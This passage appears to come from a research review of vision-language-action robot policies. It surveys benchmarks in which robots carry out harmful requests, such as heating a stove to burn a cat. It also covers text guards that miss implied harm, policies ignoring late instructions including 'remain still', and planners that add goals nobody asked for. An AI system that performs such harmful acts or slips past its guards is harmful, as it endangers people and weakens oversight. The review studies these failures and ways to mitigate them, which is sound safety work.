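|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7% | 9.8% | 70.8% |
| Task and a general request for safety | 33.7% | 10.1% | 70.0% |
| Task and the specific precaution | 22.0% | 5.9% | 73.2% |

Every scene contains a trap, so the 70.8% doesn't estimate how often robots cause trouble in ordinary use. The more important result is that the added words helped so little. In the specific version of the coffee-can scene, the robot was told that the can was supporting the bottle and that it shouldn't move the can until it had safely relocated the bottle. Across the benchmark, such explanations cut completions by a third, and the remaining ones were no safer.

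Someone who holds that all goal content comes from the instruction can call this another failure of grounding. That reply is fair, given how badly such policies handled negations and conditions in earlier tests. But it also means that the instruction is, for now, a poor way to convey this kind of content, and that any care the robots show must come from something other than the instruction.

Fan and colleagues showed that training can make a policy more likely to stay within limits the instruction leaves unsaid. They generated 1,600 runs of π0.5 on LIBERO's Spatial suite and assembled 607 pairs of runs that began from the same state and completed the task, with only one run in each pair staying within the limits. They then used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred run in each pair more probable. The share of runs within all limits rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged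 over three training seeds, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a robot's weights determine part of its behavior. π0.5 could already do these tasks both carefully and carelessly, and the training changed how often it did each without any change to the instructions. Rewarding success alone could not have caused this shift, because both runs in each pair succeeded.

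Other methods set an explicit limit on harm. SafeVLA, a training method unrelated to Fan and colleagues' benchmark despite the name, uses reinforcement learning with a constraint on the accumulated safety cost. In simplified form, the policy maximises

E[reward] − λ·(E[cost] − limit)

where E stands for the average over runs and λ, the weight on the constraint, grows while the cost is above the limit. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this leaves safety a soft objective, since the trained policy can still produce an unsafe action, and proposes enforcing explicit constraints while the robot runs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps the remedy in training but avoids a constant trade between reward and cost. It estimates the region from which the robot can stay safe, pursues reward inside that region, and trains for recovery near its edge. Averaged over five benchmarks, it reduced safety cost by 57%, and its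 success rate was 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. In each of these methods, it is the engineer who decides what counts as harm, and the user's sentence plays no part in it.

### When the requested act is itself the danger

Putting a power bank on a hot stove is dangerous, however gently it is done. An instruction to do this names the object and the place but leaves out a condition that most people would take for granted, roughly "unless that would hurt someone". *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies apply that condition.

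Chen, Gao and colleagues build scenes in matched pairs, or twins. In the safe twin the robot puts a power bank on a tray, and in the unsafe twin, on a cooktop. The skill, the setting and the difficulty of the movement stay the same, so if a robot can do the safe task, lack of ability can't explain why it doesn't do the unsafe one. The benchmark has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories, and the main experiments use ten pairs. The researchers fine-tuned four policies on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only.

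They also recorded how far each run got. A robot *attempts* a task when its gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. It *commits* when the gripper or the object it is moving reaches a position from which the harm is imminent, such as the space just above the cooktop. This catches a robot that carries out the dangerous movement and then drops the power bank, which a success score would record as safe. The table shows the averages for π0 and for VLA-Adapter, a much smaller policy, before and after the refusal training described below:

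| Policy | Fine-tuning | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks committed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Safe tasks only | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| π0 | With refusals | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| VLA-Adapter | Safe tasks only | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

After safe-only training, π0 completed unsafe tasks almost as often as safe ones. It committed to 61% of the unsafe tasks, and the per-task results average 66% for the safe ones. So when π0 starts a dangerous task but doesn't finish it, the reason is usually the same clumsiness that makes it fail at harmless tasks. On a real Franka arm with harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby and an unplugged power strip, π0 completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of unsafe ones.

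Chen, Gao and colleagues call this "hazard amplification", because completion of both safe and unsafe tasks rose during fine-tuning. The term describes the risk well, but it suggests more about the policy than the data show, since a robot that gets better at placing objects will also get better at placing them somewhere dangerous, such as on a stove.

It is also unclear what π0 was following. The twins share their movements by design, so if the cooktop is roughly where the tray was, a policy that merely recalls a learned movement will put the power bank on the cooktop even if it ignores the word "cooktop". Earlier experiments found π0 behaving this way in LIBERO. The result therefore shows that nothing stopped the policy, but not that it grounded the dangerous request and carried it out anyway, which is what a clear case of a misaligned act without a grounding failure would require.

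### Refusals and outside judges

For the refusal training, Chen, Gao and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, begins to approach, and returns to its resting position before the point of commitment. They mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations. For VLA-Adapter, completion of unsafe tasks fell from 0.22 to 0.01, and success on safe tasks hardly changed. On the real arm, π0's completion of unsafe tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and its success on safe tasks was 47.4%.

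However, the restraint may be shallow. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in twins that look and sound alike, such as handing a harmless or a dangerous object to a baby. Failures involving conspicuous hazards, such as outlets and stoves, mostly disappeared. We would expect this pattern if the policy had learned to associate certain words and objects with turning back. One could test whether it recognises danger beyond those associations by leaving a whole category of hazard out of the refusal data.

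Chen, Gao and colleagues also tried adding an external judge without changing the policy. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model, receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and can replace the policy's action with a command to hold still. Averaged over the seven categories, it caught 77% of the unsafe tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of the safe ones, but results varied widely by category. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It caught none of the hazards to property. For example, it gave throwing valuables away a risk score of only 0.10 and allowed it.

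Given only the text, the judge caught 92% of unsafe tasks but stopped 25% of safe ones. Given only the image, it caught 24% of unsafe tasks. Most of the evidence of danger was evidently in the words, as expected when an instruction mentions both a phone and a cooktop, but many dangerous requests don't make the danger so explicit.

### Ordinary tasks for harmful reasons

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) hold the act fixed and change only the reason for it. They took five tasks from LIBERO's Goal suite and wrote versions of each that tell different stories but end with the same request. One task is to turn on the stove. In the harmless version, Maria wants the stove ready for dinner. In the version that implies harm, the cat always settles on the stovetop and the speaker wants her to learn that it isn't her spot. A more direct version mentions that the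 heat will burn the cat's paws, and the bluntest states that burning them is the purpose.

π0.5 completed 97.1% of the harmless versions and 95.4%, 96.6% and 95.4% of the implied, direct and blunt ones, with 175 runs for each. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of its 560 runs with a reason attached, which could pass for caution if it hadn't failed the harmless versions too. It managed 19 of 20 runs with no reason and 19 of 20 with twenty filler words, so it was apparently the unfamiliar kind of sentence that defeated it. An experimenter who had tested only the harmful versions might have reported a robot that refuses to hurt cats.

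The three text filters that Karne and Balaji tested as external guards responded mainly to wording. They flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt instructions but at most 6% of the implied ones, although human annotators saw the harmful intent in 82% of those. With two of the filters, the policy completed the task without being flagged in 95% of the implied-harm runs. Resetting the thresholds on harmless robot instructions helped, but 50% to 90% of the implied-harm runs still got through at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 3%. Reducing that share to between 13% and 62% meant flagging about a tenth of harmless instructions. Li and colleagues note in their survey that no content filter can correct a physical act afterwards.

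### A bad value, a missing one, or missing understanding?

A language model trained on web text learns a lot about burns, poisons and electric shocks. Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that action training may suppress or bypass such knowledge, and cite their judge model's success at recognising several kinds of hazard. But the judge is a separate model with 32 billion parameters, so its success is weak evidence that π0's 3-billion-parameter backbone had this knowledge before action training.

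Karne and Balaji trained linear probes on π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and the actual models behind them to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. In the underlying language and vision-language models, the scores were close to 1. From PaliGemma to π0.5, the score fell by 0.20 for implied harm and 0.03 for blunt harm. From the vision-language model behind OpenVLA-OFT to the policy itself, it fell by 0.27 for implied harm and 0.14 for blunt harm.

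This suggests that robot training weakens the distinction, especially where the harm is only implied. But a classifier that uses only which words occur reached 0.97 on implied harm, so the original models' high scores may reflect vocabulary more than any understanding of harm. Both policies were also fine-tuned on LIBERO, so we can't tell whether broad robot training would have the same effect.

A perfect score would not show that the policy is cautious, since a policy can represent a distinction without acting on it. If none of the demonstrations connects danger with stopping, the policy may recognise a danger and still not stop the arm.

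A *bad value* would be a tendency to favour the harmful outcome, and these results give no evidence of one. π0 completed slightly fewer unsafe tasks than safe ones, and π0.5 was no more likely to turn on the stove when someone wanted the cat to burn.

*Missing understanding* is likely in some cases. A policy that takes the can from under the bottle even after a warning may have no usable representation of one object supporting another, in which case more care would not help. The weaker probe scores for implied harm also fit this explanation.

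A *missing value* is the better description when the policy can act safely but has no reason to prefer doing so. The clearest example is the preference training on LIBERO, because π0.5's own runs already included the careful movements. The stove and the cat are harder to classify. π0.5 kept most of the distinction between blunt harm and harmlessness but acted on none of it, which looks like a missing value. However, if the probe was only detecting vocabulary, π0.5 may have had little understanding of harm for a value to draw on.

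## Which demand wins when the instruction competes with another?

To find out which of two demands on a robot has priority, an experimenter has to make them conflict and record which one the robot's movement matches. Earlier experiments set the instruction against the appearance of the scene, and the task against safety. An instruction can also conflict with a task already under way, with reasoning the policy itself has written, or with a larger model's interpretation of what the user wanted.

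### Changing the instruction in mid-movement

Someone who asked for the green cup may change their mind and want the blue one when the arm has almost reached the green one. In ordinary training data, an arm that close to the green cup always goes on to grasp it.

*GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) shows this conflict on a real robot. The world-action model it describes learned from up to 30,000 hours of labelled robot data and was not fine-tuned on the test tasks. The paper reports that earlier, weaker variants often continued the old action after the instruction changed. In a test of the newer model, the team changed the requested cup from green to blue and then to orange, each time when the gripper was close to the previous cup or had begun to grasp it. The arm drifted briefly towards the old target, then redirected, and finally grasped the orange cup. When the team changed the command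 from the right arm and the green cup to the left arm and the orange cup, the robot switched arms with little visible hesitation.

In another demonstration, the instruction conflicted with the convention that shoes go in shoeboxes. The robot faced a cup, a shoe and a shoebox, and put the cup in the shoebox as asked. The developers present this as an instruction overriding a familiar association, but they don't show that the model had that association. An incomplete instruction, such as "put it in the box", could have shown whether the robot tended to choose the shoe.

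The developers label all of these demonstrations as illustrative and don't say how many attempts failed. In their quantitative tests, the instruction never changed during a task. In 295 trials with several plausible targets, the robot reached only the named one in 83.1%. The rate was at least 90% when the instruction identified the target by object type, colour, shape or simple position, but only 13.3% for picking and 26.7% for placing when it identified the target by order, as in "second from the left". So a broadly trained policy can usually use the words to choose a target when a task begins. This makes the demonstrated switches plausible, but we don't know how often they would succeed.

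### How early the old task takes over

Independent measurements exist for policies with narrower fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, used two LIBERO tasks that begin in the same scene and differ only in which of two identical bowls the robot should fetch. They changed the instruction from one task to the other at various control steps, with 40 trials per policy at each step, and counted how often the robot completed the new task:

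| Step of the change | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 36 | 39 |
| 10 | 11 | 18 |
| 15 | 0 | 2 |

The gripper typically closed on a bowl between steps 37 and 51, so the new instruction stopped working long before the robot touched anything. Even when the new instruction fails, the robot doesn't always complete the old task. In a further 160 trials per policy, with the instruction changed between steps 12 and 42, π0.5 completed the old task in 71.9% and froze in 26.9%. π0 did each about half the time.

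In the Goal suite, π0.5's success after an instruction change depended on which part of the task changed. When the new instruction named a different object, π0.5 completed it in 12 of 48 trials if the change came at step 20 and in 1 of 48 at step 60. When only the bowl's destination changed, it succeeded in every trial up to step 40 and in 14 of 16 at step 60. It failed most of these trials only when the change came at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl to the old destination.

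Li, Liu and colleagues explain this by what the arm's progress reveals. An arm moving towards a bowl shows which object it is after, but not yet where the bowl should go. If χ stands for the current images, joint positions and recent motion, they call a state "committed" when the training data leave no doubt about the instruction:

p(l | χ) = 1 for a single instruction l = g(χ)

A policy that replaced every instruction with g(χ) in committed states would have exactly the same training loss as one that used the given instruction. This is the scene shortcut again, except that the robot's progress now identifies the task, even in the Goal suite.

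The argument proves only that training allows a policy to ignore a late instruction, but the measurements suggest that this happens. A linear probe on image features computed with an empty instruction couldn't distinguish the two bowl tasks at the start. By step 10, when switches had begun to fail, it identified the task with 96% accuracy for π0 and 100% for π0.5.

The researchers also measured how much of the necessary change of course the new instruction produced. If Δ is the change in the planned movement and d is the change needed, then

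ρ = ⟨Δ, d⟩ / ‖d‖²

where ⟨Δ, d⟩ is the dot product. A value of 1 means a full correction and 0 means none. For π0.5, ρ fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.01 at step 20, although its action tokens attended to the instruction about as much as before. For π0, ρ was still 0.41 at step 20, yet π0 completed none of the 160 later switches. The new instruction was moving π0's plan by about two fifths of the necessary amount, which was never enough.

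### Is this loyalty to the old goal?

π0.5 probably continues the old task after a late change of instruction because the arm is in a position from which every demonstration went on to complete that task. It is less likely to be still pursuing its first goal, since it acts on the current images, joint angles and instruction, none of which contains the old instruction. Part of an old action chunk may still be waiting to run, but discarding it raised π0.5's success on late switches from 1.2% to no more than 5.0%.

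If the tendency to continue the old task reflected a lasting goal, it should survive a change in the arm's position. Li, Liu and colleagues built a controller called Wormhole, which moves the arm to a position taken from a successful run of the new task, shortly before the grasp, and then returns control to the policy. Success on late switches rose to 93.1% for both policies. Returning the arm to its starting pose instead gave 90.0% for π0.5 and 83.8% for π0. The policies were therefore capable of the new task, and the tendency to continue the old one did not survive either change in position, since no robot went back and completed it.

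Returning the arm to its starting pose is the more informative test of language, because the policy then needs the instruction to choose a bowl, and it used the instruction correctly. After Wormhole, the arm's position already favours the new task, so the policy could succeed while still ignoring the instruction.

*DeRail* (2026) tested more policies, and likewise discarded leftover actions at the moment of the change. It used the Goal suite and CALVIN, another simulator of tabletop tasks:

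| Policy | Goal, step 10 | Goal, step 25 | CALVIN, steps 9–15 | CALVIN, steps 21–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 13.3% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 0.8% |
| FastWAM | 82.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 58.9% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

Learning to predict future images did not prevent the problem, although LingBot-VA performed best in the Goal suite. In real-arm trials with a red and a blue block, π0 switched blocks in 14 of 40 trials when the instruction changed at step 20, and in 8 of 40 when it changed at step 30.

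In some failed switches, the robot completed a third task that nobody had requested. This is further evidence that the policy was not still following the first instruction, since a policy driven by the current state may continue any task that the state resembles. The researchers also fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then gave that instruction mid-task. If the gripper was already near an object, the arm often kept moving towards it. They give no rate for this, but the failure is worrying because a user may give such an instruction to prevent harm.

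Their remedy, Counterfactual Action Steering, works like the guidance method of Fang and colleagues, except that it contrasts the new instruction with a competing one instead of with no instruction. On CALVIN, it raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6% when the instruction changed at steps 15 to 21. Li, Liu and colleagues tried a similar contrast between the new and old instructions, but it succeeded on only 11.2% of late switches, nearly all of them soon after the instruction stopped working. In some states, these methods have almost no difference to amplify. *DeRail* shows a case in which the actions planned under four different instructions are nearly the same.

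Training on examples in which the instruction changes partway through a task addresses the cause. *SwitchVLA* (2025) trains a policy to reverse its recent movements when the robot is in contact with an object and the instruction no longer matches what it is doing. Li, Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on 589 automatically generated switching episodes. With ordinary imitation learning, the policy followed 85.2% of late switches. Adding a component that routes the instruction through a token for the named object's location raised this to 92.1%.

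*Imagining Recovery* (2026) introduces a benchmark with harder conflicts, in which some new instructions reverse the old goal. For example, the robot may be told to pull a cube it has just been pushing. It then has to undo what it has achieved as well as change course. All the skills share one tabletop, so the instruction can change without the scene changing.

### Two requests in one sentence

The instruction "put both the soup and the butter in the basket" is consistent in itself, but it competes with a learned habit if the policy learned to put the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket together. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO's 100 tasks and tested it on 13 new combinations of familiar skills, using starting states from the training tasks. The policy succeeded in 16% of trials.

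A version that writes a plan before acting had a 38% success rate. The plan lists the steps, what the robot has done so far and what comes next. Wu and colleagues suggest that the plan helps by breaking an unfamiliar request into familiar parts. Success rates ranged from 94% for tomato sauce with cream cheese to 0% for milk with butter. The scores count only full success, so they don't show how often the robot fetched one of the two objects or fell back on a trained pair.

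A policy can write the correct plan and still fail to carry it out. In a test on ten familiar tasks, the plans were always correct, but the robot failed in 8% of trials. In one of the new combinations, the plan specified the soup, but the arm took the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness between the policy's reasoning and its actions. Their success score, like others, does not measure how often the policy pursued something other than its plan.

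They then had the policy propose ten action sequences for each step of the plan, simulated the outcomes and asked GPT-4o which ones matched the plan. Executing a sequence that passed this check raised success on new combinations from 38% to 53%, with no change to the weights. The policy could therefore produce suitable movements that it didn't reliably choose. The plan evidently makes the right movement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers could test movements in copies of the simulator, but using this method on a real robot would require an accurate model of what each movement will do.

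### The instruction against the policy's own reasoning

A policy's written reasoning can also conflict with the instruction if it affects the policy's actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short text about the scene and its next movement before every chunk of ten actions. The chunk depends on the images, the instruction and this text.

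They replaced the names of objects with other names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 episodes of each combination in the Goal suite. The table gives success at the original task:

| Instruction | Correct reasoning | Corrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Corrupted | 59.3% | 11.5% |

Neither the instruction nor the reasoning text fully controls the robot. When the instruction was corrupted, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of success but still left the robot 38.0 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points before running that condition. The instruction therefore probably affects the actions directly as well as through the reasoning. Trinh and colleagues caution that some of the gap may come from the contradiction between the two texts, or from the way they inserted the reasoning.

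The robot did better when only the instruction was correct than when only the reasoning was, but this doesn't establish that the instruction has priority. The researchers changed the two texts in different ways, and most of the replacement names referred to objects that weren't in the scene, so the corrupted text often gave the robot no feasible alternative. They also examined five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove and the reasoning named a different object. In the three episodes where that object was absent, the robot turned on the stove. In the two where it was present, the robot went for it instead. Five episodes are very few, but they suggest that reasoning may have more influence when it names something the robot can reach.

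The conflict mattered most where the policy needed language to identify the task. In earlier runs, corrupting the reasoning reduced success by 19.3 points on the Goal suite but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three. Which text prevails also depends on the model. *TRAP*, an earlier study cited by Trinh and colleagues, paired reasoning with mismatched instructions. In those trials, the policy GraspVLA completed the task described in its reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the instructed task.

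Text that the policy writes for itself can thus steer the arm against the user's instruction. In normal use, the policy derives this text from the instruction, so the two usually agree. If the policy writes something the user didn't ask for, a person monitoring the robot could read and correct it. But the results of Wu and colleagues show that the person can't assume the arm will do what a correct text describes.

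### Goals that a planner adds

In many commercial robots, the part that moves the body never receives the user's sentence. A large language model interprets what the user said and selects an action, and a smaller system carries it out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, compare three intents: the user's (I_U), the one the large model infers (I_L) and the one the executor acts on (I_S). They tested four commercial robots and classified 1,388 cases in which these came apart:

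| What went wrong | Relation of the intents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The large model added a goal | I_U ≠ I_L ≈ I_S | 1,240 |
| The large model took a statement for a request | I_U ≠ I_L ≈ I_S | 70 |
| The executor misread the large model's output | I_U = I_L ≠ I_S | 78 |

Suppose someone makes a remark about music. The large model interprets the remark correctly but infers that the person would like a performance, and selects a dance. The executor then carries out the large model's instruction correctly, although nobody asked for a dance.

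These counts are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use, because they come from a program that searched for such cases over 133,400 runs and favoured the kinds of input that had already produced unexpected movements. Nearly half of the added goals (576) came from set-ups where the researchers had connected a different planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to two of the robots. No real users were involved, so the researchers had to infer intent from the text of each input. The robots also chose from lists of predefined actions, so the study is evidence about systems divided into a planner and an executor, not about the weights of VLA policies.

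The personality a manufacturer gives a robot can matter as much as what the user says. With the same 19 actions available, one robot produced 140 of these cases under one persona and none under another. A lively persona may in effect be a standing request from the manufacturer to perform. Some owners would enjoy an unrequested dance, but other additions could be dangerous. Huang and colleagues found that a robot dog could leap forward without the confirmation it normally requires, because the large model hadn't detected a request for a dangerous action.

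A VLA policy can be in the executor's position too. π0.5 writes its own subtask and acts on it, and other systems use a separate planner. Suppose a planner relays the user's wishes correctly 90% of the time, and the policy carries out 95% of the instructions it receives. The user then gets what they wanted only about 86% of the time. Improving the policy would help with the correctly relayed requests, but it would also make the robot more reliable at carrying out incorrect instructions. To find these failures, developers need to record the user's words as well as the planner's instruction and the robot's movement, because the movement can match the instruction even when the instruction is wrong.

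## Does diagnosing misalignment reduce to finding failures to follow the instruction?

A robot can carry out a wrong instruction faithfully, so a developer who only compares movements with instructions will miss some failures. The strong thesis about VLA policies, that all goal content comes from the instruction, implies that this comparison is enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. The instruction states everything the user wants.
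2. The policy adds no preferences of its own.
3. That leaves only two ways for a robot to go wrong, which are misreading the words and executing them poorly.

If all three premises hold, every unwanted act is a failure to follow the instruction, and diagnosing misalignment reduces to finding such failures.

### What the instruction leaves out

The claim that the instruction states everything is the easiest to test. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) define misalignment as robot behaviour that violates the values of the people affected, or of society, even when the user means no harm. The definition concerns what those people think the robot *should* do, rather than what it *can* do. In one of their examples, a user who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects, without saying so, that it won't mix bleach with ammonia.

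They look for misalignment at three levels. Reasoning misalignment is a fault in the plan, even if the robot never moves, as when it works out how to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Action misalignment is a fault in the movement despite a sound plan, as when a robot picks up a bag of crisps as planned but crushes them by gripping too hard. Reasoning-action misalignment is a mismatch between the reasoning and the movement. The robot may write a sensible plan and do something else, or do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons.

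The robot with the crisps did what the words asked. A defender of the reduction can reply that the user obviously wanted the crisps whole, so the instruction implied that too. But then "following the instruction" means doing whatever the user would want, which is most of what people mean by alignment, and the reduction gives developers no reason to think that comparing words with movements is enough.

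*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, distinguishes misalignment from failure to follow the instruction. It defines an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably count as a step towards the task, even if it doesn't succeed. By this standard, a robot arm's reach for the bag is aligned even if it misses, but lifting the bag and crushing it is misaligned because the damage is an undesired consequence.

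However, the policy could have crushed the bag because the gripper can't regulate its force, or because the policy can grip gently but has no tendency to do so. To tell which, it would help to know whether the same policy sometimes lifts the bag gently. Fan and colleagues found this kind of variation in π0.5, which did the same LIBERO tasks both carefully and carelessly.

Showing that a policy represents a fact internally wouldn't be enough to diagnose misalignment either. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover an object's mass from the internal activity of every VLA tested, but treats whether mass changes the policy's actions as a separate question. LIBERO gives every object the same density, so an object's mass depends only on its size. Its tasks therefore provide no training signal for handling a full carton differently from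 an empty one. The researchers created this difference themselves, for example by adding 277 g of milk to a carton.

### Are unwanted defaults just gaps in the data?

Part of the evidence against the second premise is Jang and colleagues' finding that policies start moving, and often finish a task, without being given one. The best defence of the premise is that these defaults only reflect gaps in training coverage. A policy has to output some movement for every input. For inputs the demonstrations didn't cover, it outputs something close to the movements they did show, and it seems odd to call that a preference.

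Chen and colleagues tested a training remedy, and their results support this defence. They repeated their 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes on a policy whose training included the same instructions in rearranged scenes. The share of trials with familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%, and the share in which the policy at least roughly followed the change rose from 27% to 48%, though part of this may come from other differences between the two policies' training. As the defence predicts, the improvement did not extend to changes of object in the Spatial suite, which the policy still ignored and which none of the new demonstrations contained.

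Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the defence. The original demonstrations in the CALVIN simulator already pair the same instruction with different movements in different scenes. A π0.5 policy trained on them in the ordinary way completed five tasks in a row 58% of the time. When Chen and colleagues put matching demonstrations into the same training update, without adding any data, the figure rose to 76%. They trained only one policy each way, but the result suggests that a policy can fail to learn a distinction that its data contain.

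Shah and colleagues give a clearer case from reinforcement learning. Their agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always around during its 25-step training episodes. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Better coverage fixed the problem when the agent was trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters. But the original training already contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since the agent had been rewarded for apples and never for shields.

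A gap also doesn't determine which behaviour will fill it. Shah and colleagues point out that when two sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the network's built-in biases and chance determine which one training finds. In tests by Jang and colleagues without an instruction, SmolVLA went to the stove, while three other checkpoints favoured the bowl and the plate. As far as the documentation shows, all four had learned from the same LIBERO suites.

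The defence is probably right about where these tendencies come from, and it is useful for working out how to remove them. But the reduction holds only if the tendencies don't exist, and a tendency in the weights is still real even if a gap in the data explains it.

### Neither misread nor badly executed

The third premise overlooks cases in which the policy has located the right object but the arm moves competently somewhere else. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* cut the routes from words to actions in π0.5 and found that the moved object's new location was already helping to guide the arm, while a second effect of the same instruction was pulling the arm back to the object's old location.

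Jiang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the grounding problem centres on the *use* of encoded language. This is a reasonable way to use the word "grounding", but if it covers both finding the plate and using its location to direct the arm, the third premise becomes true by definition.

A system with several parts can go wrong in the same way. In some of the commercial robots that Huang and colleagues tested, the large model interpreted the user's request correctly, but the component that executed its output couldn't distinguish text that resembled an action from an action it was supposed to carry out.

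A more basic problem with reducing diagnosis to finding failures is that a policy can do what it was told for the wrong reasons, which leaves no failure to find. A policy that has learned the plate's location, rather than how to recognize the plate, will fetch it successfully until someone moves it. A developer who examines only failed runs will discover this shortcut only after the robot is deployed in a kitchen where the plate's position varies.

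### One misplaced bowl, five explanations

Chen and colleagues open their paper with a π0.5 policy that was asked to put a plate on the cabinet but cleanly grasped the bowl and put it there instead. How could we find out why?

Suppose a policy learned one task in each of two kitchens. In kitchen A, it learned to put the bowl on the cabinet. The bowl was on the left of the table, and a plate that the task didn't involve was on the right. In kitchen B, it learned to put the plate on the cabinet, and the plate was on the left. We now tell the robot in kitchen A to put the plate on the cabinet, and it puts the bowl there instead.

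This could be a capability error, in which the policy tries to move the plate and can't. It could be failed grounding, in which the network never connects the word "plate" with the plate in view. It could be a scene shortcut, in which the look of kitchen A triggers the bowl task whatever the instruction is. It could be an instruction shortcut, in which the word "plate" sends the arm to the left, where the plate was in kitchen B and where the bowl is now. Or the bowl task may be the policy's default, which it carries out because a sentence it has never received in this kitchen has the same effect as no instruction.

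The table below is constructed. It lists what each explanation predicts, and nobody has measured these outcomes.

| Test | Capability error | Failed grounding | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Default task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen A, ask for the bowl (trained instruction) | Places bowl | Places bowl | Places bowl | Places bowl | Places bowl |
| Kitchen A, remove the bowl, ask for the plate | Fumbles plate | No particular pull towards plate | Closes on air at left, or turns to plate | Closes on air at left | Closes on air at left, or turns to plate |
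| Kitchen A, empty instruction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Places bowl | No reason to place bowl | Places bowl |
| Kitchen A, move the plate to the front, ask for it | Follows plate, fumbles it | Places bowl | Places bowl | Places bowl | Places bowl |
| Kitchen B, ask for the plate (trained there) | Fumbles plate | No clear prediction | Places plate | Places plate | Places plate |

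The neat placement of the bowl already counts against a capability error, because a robot that was simply bad at handling plates should still have reached for the plate. If the robot also places the plate successfully in kitchen B, it can handle plates, at least in that position. Asking for the bowl in kitchen A can't distinguish between the explanations, since they all predict success, but it is still worth doing because a failure would point to another cause, such as a faulty camera.

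Testing with the empty instruction distinguishes the two shortcuts. Without the word "plate", the policy can't be using a location it learned to associate with that word, so a robot that still puts the bowl on the cabinet is probably responding to the scene or following a default.

Removing the bowl can be the most informative test if the arm then turns to the plate. That would show that the policy can find and handle the plate, and that it had failed partly because the bowl was there. Fang and colleagues got this kind of result when they removed the trained object.

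Moving the plate is of limited use and can mislead us. If we put the plate on the left and the bowl somewhere else, both shortcuts send the arm to the plate, so the policy appears to follow the instruction perfectly.

Two ties remain after all five tests. The scene shortcut and the default task predict the same result in every row. To tell them apart, we would need a second task that the policy has learned in kitchen A. A policy with a default task would follow a clear instruction to do the second task, but one relying on a scene shortcut would not. Xie and Alanwar saw instructions override defaults in the Goal suite, while scene habits persisted in the Object suite. Training the policy on a second task in kitchen A could weaken the shortcut we are trying to detect, so it would be better to start with a scene where it has already learned two tasks.

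Failed grounding is also hard to rule out, because it can occur alongside either shortcut. The policy may fall back on memory because it can't find the plate, or it may find the plate and still be drawn to the left. The arm moves the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention inside the network, such as the guidance method in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. When the target had been moved, that method got π0.5 to reach milk but not BBQ sauce.

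The same reasoning gives a different answer in the real case, which took place in the Goal suite. One scene there fits ten tasks, so the policy can't have chosen this task from the scene alone. A default behavior is also unlikely, since the π0.5 checkpoint that Jang and colleagues tested mostly put the bowl on the plate when it had no instruction, though the two studies may have used different checkpoints. If the policy had relied on a remembered location for the plate, the arm should have gone to the plate. The most likely explanation is instruction-action binding, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The new sentence closely resembles "put the bowl on the cabinet" and triggered the movement the policy had learned for that instruction.

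### When does a disposition deserve to be called a goal?

Identifying what moved the robot's arm doesn't settle whether that influence is a goal. The case for calling it one would be stronger if the robot showed the same tendency across scenes, worked around obstacles and persisted despite contrary instructions.

Some of the game-playing agents that Langosco and colleagues trained meet the first two conditions. Their CoinRun agent dodged obstacles on its way to the end of the level, even when the coin was elsewhere. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and then went to that corner in new mazes wherever the cheese was. It still relied on location when the cheese's position in training varied within a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region was quite large. The third condition doesn't apply to these agents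 because they received no instructions.

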